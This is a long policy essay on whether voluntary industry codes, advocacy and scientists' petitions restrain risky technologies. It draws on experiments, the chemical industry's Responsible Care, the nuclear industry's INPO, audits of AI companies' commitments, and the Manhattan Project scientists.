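This is a serious problem for groups that warn about new technologies, because scientists seldom know which experiment or machine would cross the threshold. More research may narrow the range, which could be valuable even if some doubt remains. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would survive a small uncertainty about the threshold but collapse once the uncertainty passed a certain point, and their results strongly supported this. Even a vague warning may be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the later experiments and notes that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

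Talk can also keep willing people from giving up. In another experiment of this type, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Cooperative players then kept cooperating even after their group had fallen behind, but committed free riders didn't change their behavior.

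### How many people it takes to change a convention

A convention differs from a common pot because nobody gains by doing something different from everyone else. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a committed minority has to be to replace a convention. They used ten groups of 20 people, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, and paid them to agree on a name for a person in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to insist on another. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random and varied the share of confederates.

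Minorities below about 25% failed, and those that reached that size won over most of the group. In one trial a single extra person made the difference, much as in Granovetter's riot example. *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, in Atlas of Science, explains that classical theory would put the tipping point at 51%, since nobody should switch until most people have. But people remember only their recent encounters. A chance run of meetings with the minority can persuade one person to switch, and that person then makes such runs more likely for everyone else.

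Centola and colleagues expect the critical mass to vary with the setting, although campaigners sometimes quote the 25% figure as if it were a law of politics. The experiment's setting was unusually favourable. Participants lost nothing by switching names once others had switched, and none had a financial interest in the old name. The confederates also never wavered, unlike most people who sign an open letter. The result may apply to what engineers regard as normal practice, such as testing a product before release, but it is little guide to the behaviour of rival companies, which can gain by holding out.

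### Reading a code of ethics

If a profession's code could change its members' decisions by itself, the lack of penalties would matter less. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it could, with 105 professional software developers and 63 software engineering students. They showed the ACM's code of ethics to some of the participants, then asked all of them what they would do in eleven short scenarios that raised ethical problems at work.

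The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This was an easier test than a real job would be, since no manager was pressing for a deadline and participants risked nothing by answering ethically. It was also a narrow test, because participants read the code once, just before answering, and many may already have held the views it contains. A code might still work over several years of training, or give an engineer something to cite when refusing an order. But the experiment is evidence against the hope that a society can improve decisions simply by publishing its code and getting members to read it.

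### Which dangers move the public

Campaigners who can't punish a company often try to turn the public against its actions, so they need to know which dangers will make people act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers compared how willing this made them to act. On the index they used, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index appears to be relative, since the highest harm scored exactly 100, so the 14 shouldn't be read as 14% of people being willing to act.

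*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an earlier message test with 1,063 respondents, also ranked existential risk last, in every demographic group, though it differed from the later study in ranking jobs and children first. These results are awkward for groups whose main concern is extinction, but they don't show that those groups should stop talking about it. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms.

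Events can also change how people respond to a message. The consultancy Engagious (2026) ran two rounds of American focus groups, described in *AI message testing August 2026*. In the first, participants tended to treat catastrophic risk as conjecture. In the second, moderators told participants about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the larger risks began to seem plausible to them. Focus groups are small, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two rounds, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. Still, the Social Change Lab's ranking predates these focus groups by months, and extinction might do better in a new trial that opened with such an incident.

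Who delivers a message may matter less than scientists' groups hope. In a randomised test with 2,142 people, Brodeur found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation, with little difference between those delivered by a scientist and those delivered by a journalist. Expertise may still help scientists gain access to officials, who have more reason than the public to care where a claim comes from.

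### From saying to signing

Most persuasion experiments measure only what people say they would do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also gave participants real petitions to sign. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed some of them a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. A control group saw no statement. Participants then said whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, and at the end they received a link to the one they had chosen.

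About 43% said they would sign, and about 3% of the sample did. Friction probably explains some of the gap, since the polling company didn't let the researchers put the link next to the question. In the Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation, which suggests that the gap depends heavily on the cause and on how easy it is to sign. A poll in which 43% of people promise to act could therefore be consistent with very different amounts of action.

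The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64%, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by 3 to 3.5 points. The researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. A single message seems to produce only attention, the lowest of the five levels of effect, and even that seems to fade unless somebody repeats the message.

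People are also poor judges of what will motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a trial that researchers ran with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on over 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages did better, as did messages about floods close to home and those that told people what to do instead of asking. An advocacy group that relied on opinion polls would have chosen less effective messages. Responding to a post takes little effort, though, and people who click on a message may not still be attending meetings a year later.

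### Radical flanks

Many movements have a radical flank, a part that makes more extreme demands or uses more extreme tactics than the rest. Moderates often fear that it discredits them, but it could also help them by making their position look reasonable. AI campaigners, among others, disagree about which effect is stronger.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description never changed, and another group in the same movement, whose methods or aims varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, the moderate group seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect.

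This is good evidence for the contrast effect, but the experimental conditions favoured it. The descriptions clearly distinguished the two groups, whereas a newspaper reader may remember only that "activists" blocked a road. The experiments also measured support for a moderate group, which can rise without any politician changing a vote.

Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* tested material closer to what readers actually see. The researchers collected mainstream British news articles about disruptive environmental protests over two years and drew 100 at random, giving more weight to those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who hadn't. Readers were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue. The effects on opinion were mixed but mostly positive, so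 fears that disruption turns people against a cause look exaggerated, at least for this cause in this country. The researchers measured attitudes straight after reading, and the effects may not have lasted, given how quickly opinions returned to normal in Battiston and colleagues' study.

Neither experiment shows that a movement should create a radical flank. Both leave out how the police, the courts and opponents would respond to one. A group trusted with private briefings might also lose its access if officials associated it with sabotage.

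### From students to companies and states

Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 each for two hours, so it may be impossible to learn from them how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake. This objection applies more strongly to some of the results than to others.

Someone might feel bad enough about breaking a promise to give up €5 to avoid it, which is nearly enough to cover the cost of keeping a pledge in the Magdeburg game. If the same person ran a company and keeping the promise cost €50 million, their guilt would have to be ten million times stronger to have the same effect. Fines, lost contracts and trade restrictions can grow with the stakes because somebody sets their size. The finding that penalties sustain cooperation should therefore apply to companies better than any finding that people cooperate without them. The experiments in which cooperation failed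 should also count for more than the successes, because students who break pledges save only a few euros and companies have far more to gain.

The experiments also lacked some conditions that help people cooperate in real life. The students were anonymous, knew exactly when the game would end and had no reputation to protect afterwards. Companies deal with the same regulators, customers and rivals for decades, and they can sign contracts. Fehr and Gächter's results suggest that lasting relationships matter, since students who stayed in the same group gave twice as much as those in reshuffled groups, even without punishment. But their contributions still collapsed by the last round, and restraint among developers may collapse in the same way as a technological race nears its end.

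Companies and governments are also less likely than the students were to punish spontaneously, because one person's anger is not enough to make them act. A director who wants to punish a rival for breaking an agreement has to persuade a board that it is worth the money, and a minister who wants sanctions has to face the exporters who will lose sales. Organisations can, however, agree on penalties in advance, which the students had no chance to do.

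Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. A country that loses more from such restrictions than it gains from free riding will want to join as long as it expects the others to join too, even if its government does not fear the danger or know where the threshold lies.

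## What companies did after signing voluntary codes

A company that ignores a voluntary code it has signed usually faces no definite loss, unlike a country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which lost trade. What companies do after signing is therefore a good test of whether promises work without penalties. The best evidence comes from the American chemical industry, whose plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, two years before the industry adopted a code. The reports cover both companies that signed and those that didn't.

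### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites polls in which favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that had begun in Canada, and required every member to adopt it.

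The code listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Companies also assessed their own progress every year. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant hired by the association to add up the results initially saw how individual companies had done.

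The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the code's first decade. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did put some pressure on lagging members. From 1996 the board gave their names to a committee, board and staff members urged them to do more, and some of the companies reportedly resigned. But a company that resigned could go on making chemicals as before, so its departure may have improved the association's record without making any plant cleaner.

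### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for its size and line of business. Without this adjustment, a small, careless plant could have looked cleaner than a large, careful one.

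The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, as Olson's account of privileged groups would predict. They also appeared dirtier than other companies in the same industries. This fits the prediction that a code without screening attracts companies with something to hide, though members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a second method, which in effect compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left, they could no longer distinguish the difference from chance. They found no benefit from membership with either method, though the second had little data because few companies joined or left during the period.

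The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have presented the code as a success if nobody had looked at non-members. Non-members did better than members, and the reason is less clear. The researchers raise the possibility that the code directed critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the code helped to reduce pollution, but comparing members with non-members would make it look ineffective.

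The comparison could also mislead because companies chose whether to join. A company might sign because it was struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, which would make the code look useless, or because it had already planned large cuts, which would make the code look effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 1,523 companies and 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. For each plant they measured, they looked to the company's other plants for something that would make the company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the measured plant.

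In an example from Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, Dow Chemical comes under pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code now costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the improvements anyway. If Dow joins, the code also covers its plant in Louisiana, which is under no such pressure. The researchers can then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable. For companies with only one plant, the researchers used other variables, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

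This method fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana in some other way. The code would look better than it was if Dow's engineers copied the cleaner process in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production there. Statistical tests can catch some of these problems but can't rule them all out.

On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution intensity (roughly, pollution per employee) compared with similar plants outside the code. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity was 7% to 9% higher. In their final results, published in 2013, the two economists used a larger dataset of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of reductions. The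 estimates of harm vary considerably with the data and method. The lack of benefit is a firmer finding because both research teams found it.

### Fewer accidents, steadier share prices

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did much better at reducing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. According to their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the accidents companies had to report were those with at least one death or three people in hospital. A simpler method, which paired members' plants with similar plants outside the code, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save about $180 million a year.

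Companies' interests may explain why a code could make plants safer without making them cleaner. An explosion wrecks the company's equipment, injures its workers and gets into the news. Routine emissions mostly harm neighbours, who may never find out. In terms of the condition g ≤ pL, a company gains less by neglecting explosions than by neglecting emissions, and outsiders are much more likely to notice. The code may have worked by teaching managers how to prevent accidents they already wanted to prevent.

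When a chemical company had an accident, share prices fell over the following days at other companies with related operations, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this effect grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its programme. Investors had become calmer about the industry, although its members were not cutting their emissions any faster than other companies. King, who worked on both this study and the one on emissions, called the programme a financial success but worried that such programmes could gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public.

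Misplaced trust in voluntary codes is most harmful when it takes the place of a law. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gives an example from electricity generation. After political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, power companies adopted a voluntary plan for managing it. The plan made a law seem less necessary, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water, though a law might not have prevented the collapse.

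### Adding outside inspectors

The chemical industry accepted some of the criticism. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* recounts that, after some initial resistance, the association changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline members that fell short. Quality Digest reports that, under the new rules, outside auditors had to certify companies at their headquarters and plants, and the association posted each company's performance data on its website. Certification became compulsory in 2005.

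Adding third-party certification should have been a good test of whether the original code had failed for lack of monitoring. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents, though serious accidents are rare enough that it could have missed a modest improvement. King was more hopeful, reporting in the Tuck article that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

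The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Nash describes an earlier, optional form of verification in which reviewers confirmed that a company had a documented plan for transport accidents but did not evaluate whether the plan worked. Compulsory certification also concentrated on management systems. An auditor who checks procedures will catch a company that lacks a plan, but may miss a leaking pipe at a company whose plan is excellent. More monitoring increases p, the chance of detection, only for the faults monitors look for.

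Chemical manufacturers were more demanding as customers than their trade association was. Responsible Care required them to check the companies that distributed their chemicals. Nash recounts interviews with sixteen manufacturers, all of which had begun auditing the carriers that moved their products. A handful had stopped using distributors that failed to meet their criteria. The distributors' trade association then became stricter than the manufacturers' association had been. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to take part in an outside review of their environmental policies, and it later expelled nine more for refusing on-site inspections.

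The distributors accepted tougher rules because their customers and suppliers could take business elsewhere, and a single shared audit was less trouble than a separate one from every manufacturer. The enforcement came from outside companies that had no regulatory power. Nash had no data on whether the distributors became safer, so the case is evidence of stricter rules and some penalties, but not of reduced danger.

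### The nuclear industry's inspectors

After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. They gave it a much more intrusive role than the chemical association ever had. Every two years, INPO sent about twenty people, including staff on loan from other power companies, to each nuclear site. The team spent two weeks there and graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling.

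Once a year INPO's president met privately with the companies' chief executives and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The chemical association also relied on peer pressure, but INPO's grades came from inspectors, and the industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight. A nuclear company that left INPO therefore risked losing its insurance, whereas a chemical company could resign from its association and keep operating.

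Even so, the insurer and the other chief executives could not always get a company to change. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the company's response remained inadequate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a reopening plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several executives lost their jobs.

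The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, which was then the largest in the regulator's history, though the entire fine equaled only half a percent of the total cost. The regulator was formidable because it could stop a plant from earning money. INPO lacked this power, but it could tell the regulator where to look.

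| | Who checked | What a failing company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before compulsory certification | The company itself | Membership, in principle |
| The chemical distributors' code | Outside auditors | Membership and customers |
| INPO | Inspectors, many on loan from other power companies | Insurance and, through the regulator, permission to operate |

The nuclear industry's safety record improved. It had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the oil spill commission credits INPO with part of the progress. But every nuclear company joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The regulator and the insurers were also inspecting plants throughout, and operators were gaining experience. The evidence for INPO is therefore more encouraging than the evidence on Responsible Care but less rigorous. The Union of Concerned Scientists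 has at times accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough scepticism, and has asked whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

INPO also had an easier task. King and Lenox note that it dealt with few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. A power company doesn't risk losing customers when it tells another about a faulty valve. Oil companies compete much more directly and guard their technical secrets.

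Oil drilling allows a comparison that nuclear power doesn't, because many of the same companies operated in both American and European waters. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died on the job more than four times as often, per hour worked, as those in European waters. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. In the United States, the industry's main lobbying organisation also wrote the industry's safety standards, which the government often adopted as regulations. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Drilling conditions may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to blame the companies' character when the same companies did better in Europe.

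### Why competitors rarely punish one another

Chemical companies could not simply have agreed to fine or boycott their worst members. Joint punishment by rivals is suspect under antitrust law because cartels also use it to keep their members in line. If five manufacturers refuse to deal with a sixth, the reason may be that it is dangerous or only that it charges less, and they have an incentive to say it is dangerous in either case. King and Lenox cite antitrust law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. The oil spill commission thought oil executives would want assurances that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims.

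The restrictions still allow some enforcement. The distributors' association expelled members, and a manufacturer can stop using a distributor it considers unsafe, as long as it decides this on its own. Regulators and advocacy groups aren't competitors, so they can criticise or penalise a company without seeming to want its customers. A campaign group can rank companies and urge the public to avoid the worst, which would be legally risky for a rival company to do.

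King and Lenox concluded that codes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could include campaign groups and the press. But these outsiders need data. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law forced chemical plants to report what they released, and they thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

### What AI companies disclose

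AI is one of the harder industries to investigate because researchers lack comparable long-term data on how dangerous each company's models are. They have mostly had to study what companies publish about themselves.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies' promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting on their limitations. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what it promised.

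The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers didn't find enough evidence in a company's public documents that it had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke the promise, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The lowest scores were for the promise to protect model weights, where silence is easiest to excuse because a detailed description of a company's security may help thieves. Some signatories also had few weights to protect because they largely don't develop models.

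High scores are also hard to interpret. A company can earn a point for advancing AI safety research even if its models remain dangerous, and none of the 30 questions measures how much danger is left. The six companies with the highest scores all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and may have been doing most of these things before they promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after signing on what they did to keep each commitment, partly to show whether the promise changed anything. Their audit measures disclosure, which is useful because outsiders can't enforce a promise they know nothing about.

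### What outside reviewers say about safety

A few reviewers have tried to assess the danger itself. In early 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risks from AI agents that these companies used internally (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR (2026) also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, and in its updated review anticipated how the company would revise the public version. An outside reviewer can therefore get a company to correct what it says. But the companies take part by choice, and METR has no regulator behind it that could shut anything down.

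METR's next review of Anthropic, published in October 2026, shows how far disclosure and safety can diverge. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

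Anthropic would have earned credit in a disclosure audit for publishing a 186-page report. METR instead judged the report's argument, and was not confident that even its own methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mostly because of what the models can't yet do, it may rise with the next model even if Anthropic keeps all its promises.

Giving such reviewers the power to halt development would not necessarily solve this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, discusses a proposal to make companies stop development unless they can convince outside auditors that a model is safe. He argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. With strong commercial pressure to continue, auditors might give dangerous work a "stamp of approval". INPO's inspectors could recognise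 unsafe conduct such as an operator sleeping on duty, but the science of AI safety may have to improve before inspection of AI companies can achieve as much.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had committed to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, a decision that critics later cited in the MisAnthropic Statement. No law or contract had obliged the company to keep the commitment, so it could remove it by changing its own policy.

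The usual argument against a unilateral pause is that rivals take over the work and may do it less carefully, as in the example of the ten laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in November 2026. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This is a promise of a kind, but it depends on what the company believes, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

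In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down a little anyway. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

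This is evidence against the view that companies never restrain themselves without a penalty. Anthropic accepted a real disadvantage that nobody could have forced on it. It may have expected some benefit to its reputation, and advocacy may have played a part, but outsiders could not easily establish either.

The effect on the race as a whole is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay, so most of the progress the company gives up may happen anyway.

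Anthropic made a second promise that could matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies this rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about 37 days. The delays can add up because the wait applies to every new model, but the effect remains modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

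Both estimates depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development, which nobody can yet check against experience. They also leave out some of what Anthropic hoped to gain. If the company uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal its model, the delay will reduce the danger even if it postpones nothing. Outsiders can judge this only if they can examine the security work.

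Critics thought the measures far too small. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's position to proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

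Amodei's reasoning suggests why a voluntary delay is unlikely to be much longer. A company whose rivals are only a few months behind can perhaps keep its lead if it waits six weeks, but probably not if it waits a year. He has therefore asked Congress for rules. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists proposals that include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A law would slow Anthropic's American rivals too, but not developers in China. Lifland doubts that the American lead is anywhere near long enough to make AI safe without an international agreement.

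## A case study of scientists and nuclear weapons

In 1944, a year before the first nuclear test, atomic scientists were already asking for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They had advantages that few advocates have had since: they were building the technology, some of them could get a meeting with a president, and their main forecast turned out to be right.

How much the scientists achieved is disputed. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, in a report on the scientists of the Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the bomb), conclude that expertise, prestige, access and good arguments are not enough, and that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives experts much more credit. He argues that an American "epistemic community" played a key role in creating the ideas and practice of nuclear arms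 control. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow.

### Bohr's two meetings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating international control before an arms race began. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that his memorandum to Roosevelt asked for openness and a "guarantee of common security" but didn't explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing weapons.

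Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill was furious. In September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the proposal, as Byers (2002) recounts in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*. Churchill came to think that Bohr should be detained as a security risk, according to *The atomic bomb* (2017). Einstein suggested that he and Bohr could approach leading scientists in other countries themselves, but Bohr felt bound by wartime secrecy.

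Bohr is a good example for Burja and Lerangis because he failed despite his fame and access. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked Bohr's plan. If so, even persuading a decision-maker wasn't enough, because the decision also depended on an ally. But Roosevelt may simply have been polite. Ord adds that the plan would have given up little, because Soviet spies already had the secrets, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the arms race.

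### The Franck Report

By 1945 the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its urgent work, and its scientists had time to discuss what would follow. On 11 June, a committee under the physicist James Franck completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. The report proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

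The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. It argued that revealing the bomb would start the arms race, so a country that expected a race should delay the revelation and use the time to extend its lead. The report said that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" and suggested stationing inspectors at uranium mines or accounting for every pound of uranium mined.

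Franck and colleagues estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a much longer monopoly. His forecast was less accurate than the scientists', but he persuaded President Harry Truman. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that secrecy helped Groves win such arguments, because he could always say that his opponents hadn't seen the evidence.

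The report also came too late. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, had agreed on 1 June that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering memo that Byers thinks was meant to weaken it. He then joined Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer in advising the committee. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) admitted that scientists disagreed, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It did recommend telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon beforehand.

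Officials did listen to four scientists, but they had chosen those four themselves, and the four supported what the committee had already decided. When experts disagree, an official can follow the ones who agree with him, which makes it hard to tell whether their advice had any effect.

### How the petition missed Truman

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist on Franck's committee, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. In the spring of 1945 he tried to see Roosevelt again, but the president died before opening Einstein's letter of introduction. Szilard then got a meeting at Truman's White House, which sent him on to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, a companion article to Burja and Lerangis's report, quotes Byrnes as saying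 of their meeting that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression".

In July Szilard turned to a petition, and its first version asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures in Chicago, and *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945) records that he rewrote it to broaden its support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that the bomb might be used if the Americans published their surrender terms and Japan refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed it. Another 67 signed a related text at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the military stopped it from circulating further. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

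Howard Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, later used the National Archives to trace the petition's route. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* counts about 152 signatures across three versions. Colleagues had pressed Szilard to use official channels, so he gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. It reached the office of the secretary of war on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad, and an assistant put it in the secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima five days later. Ord says that Byrnes stopped the petition, but the archival record points to Groves and the War Department.

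A 1946 War Department memo gives the official reasons for not sending the petition on. Staff considered the use of the bomb settled and thought the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel of four, so they decided that "no useful purpose would be served" by doing so.

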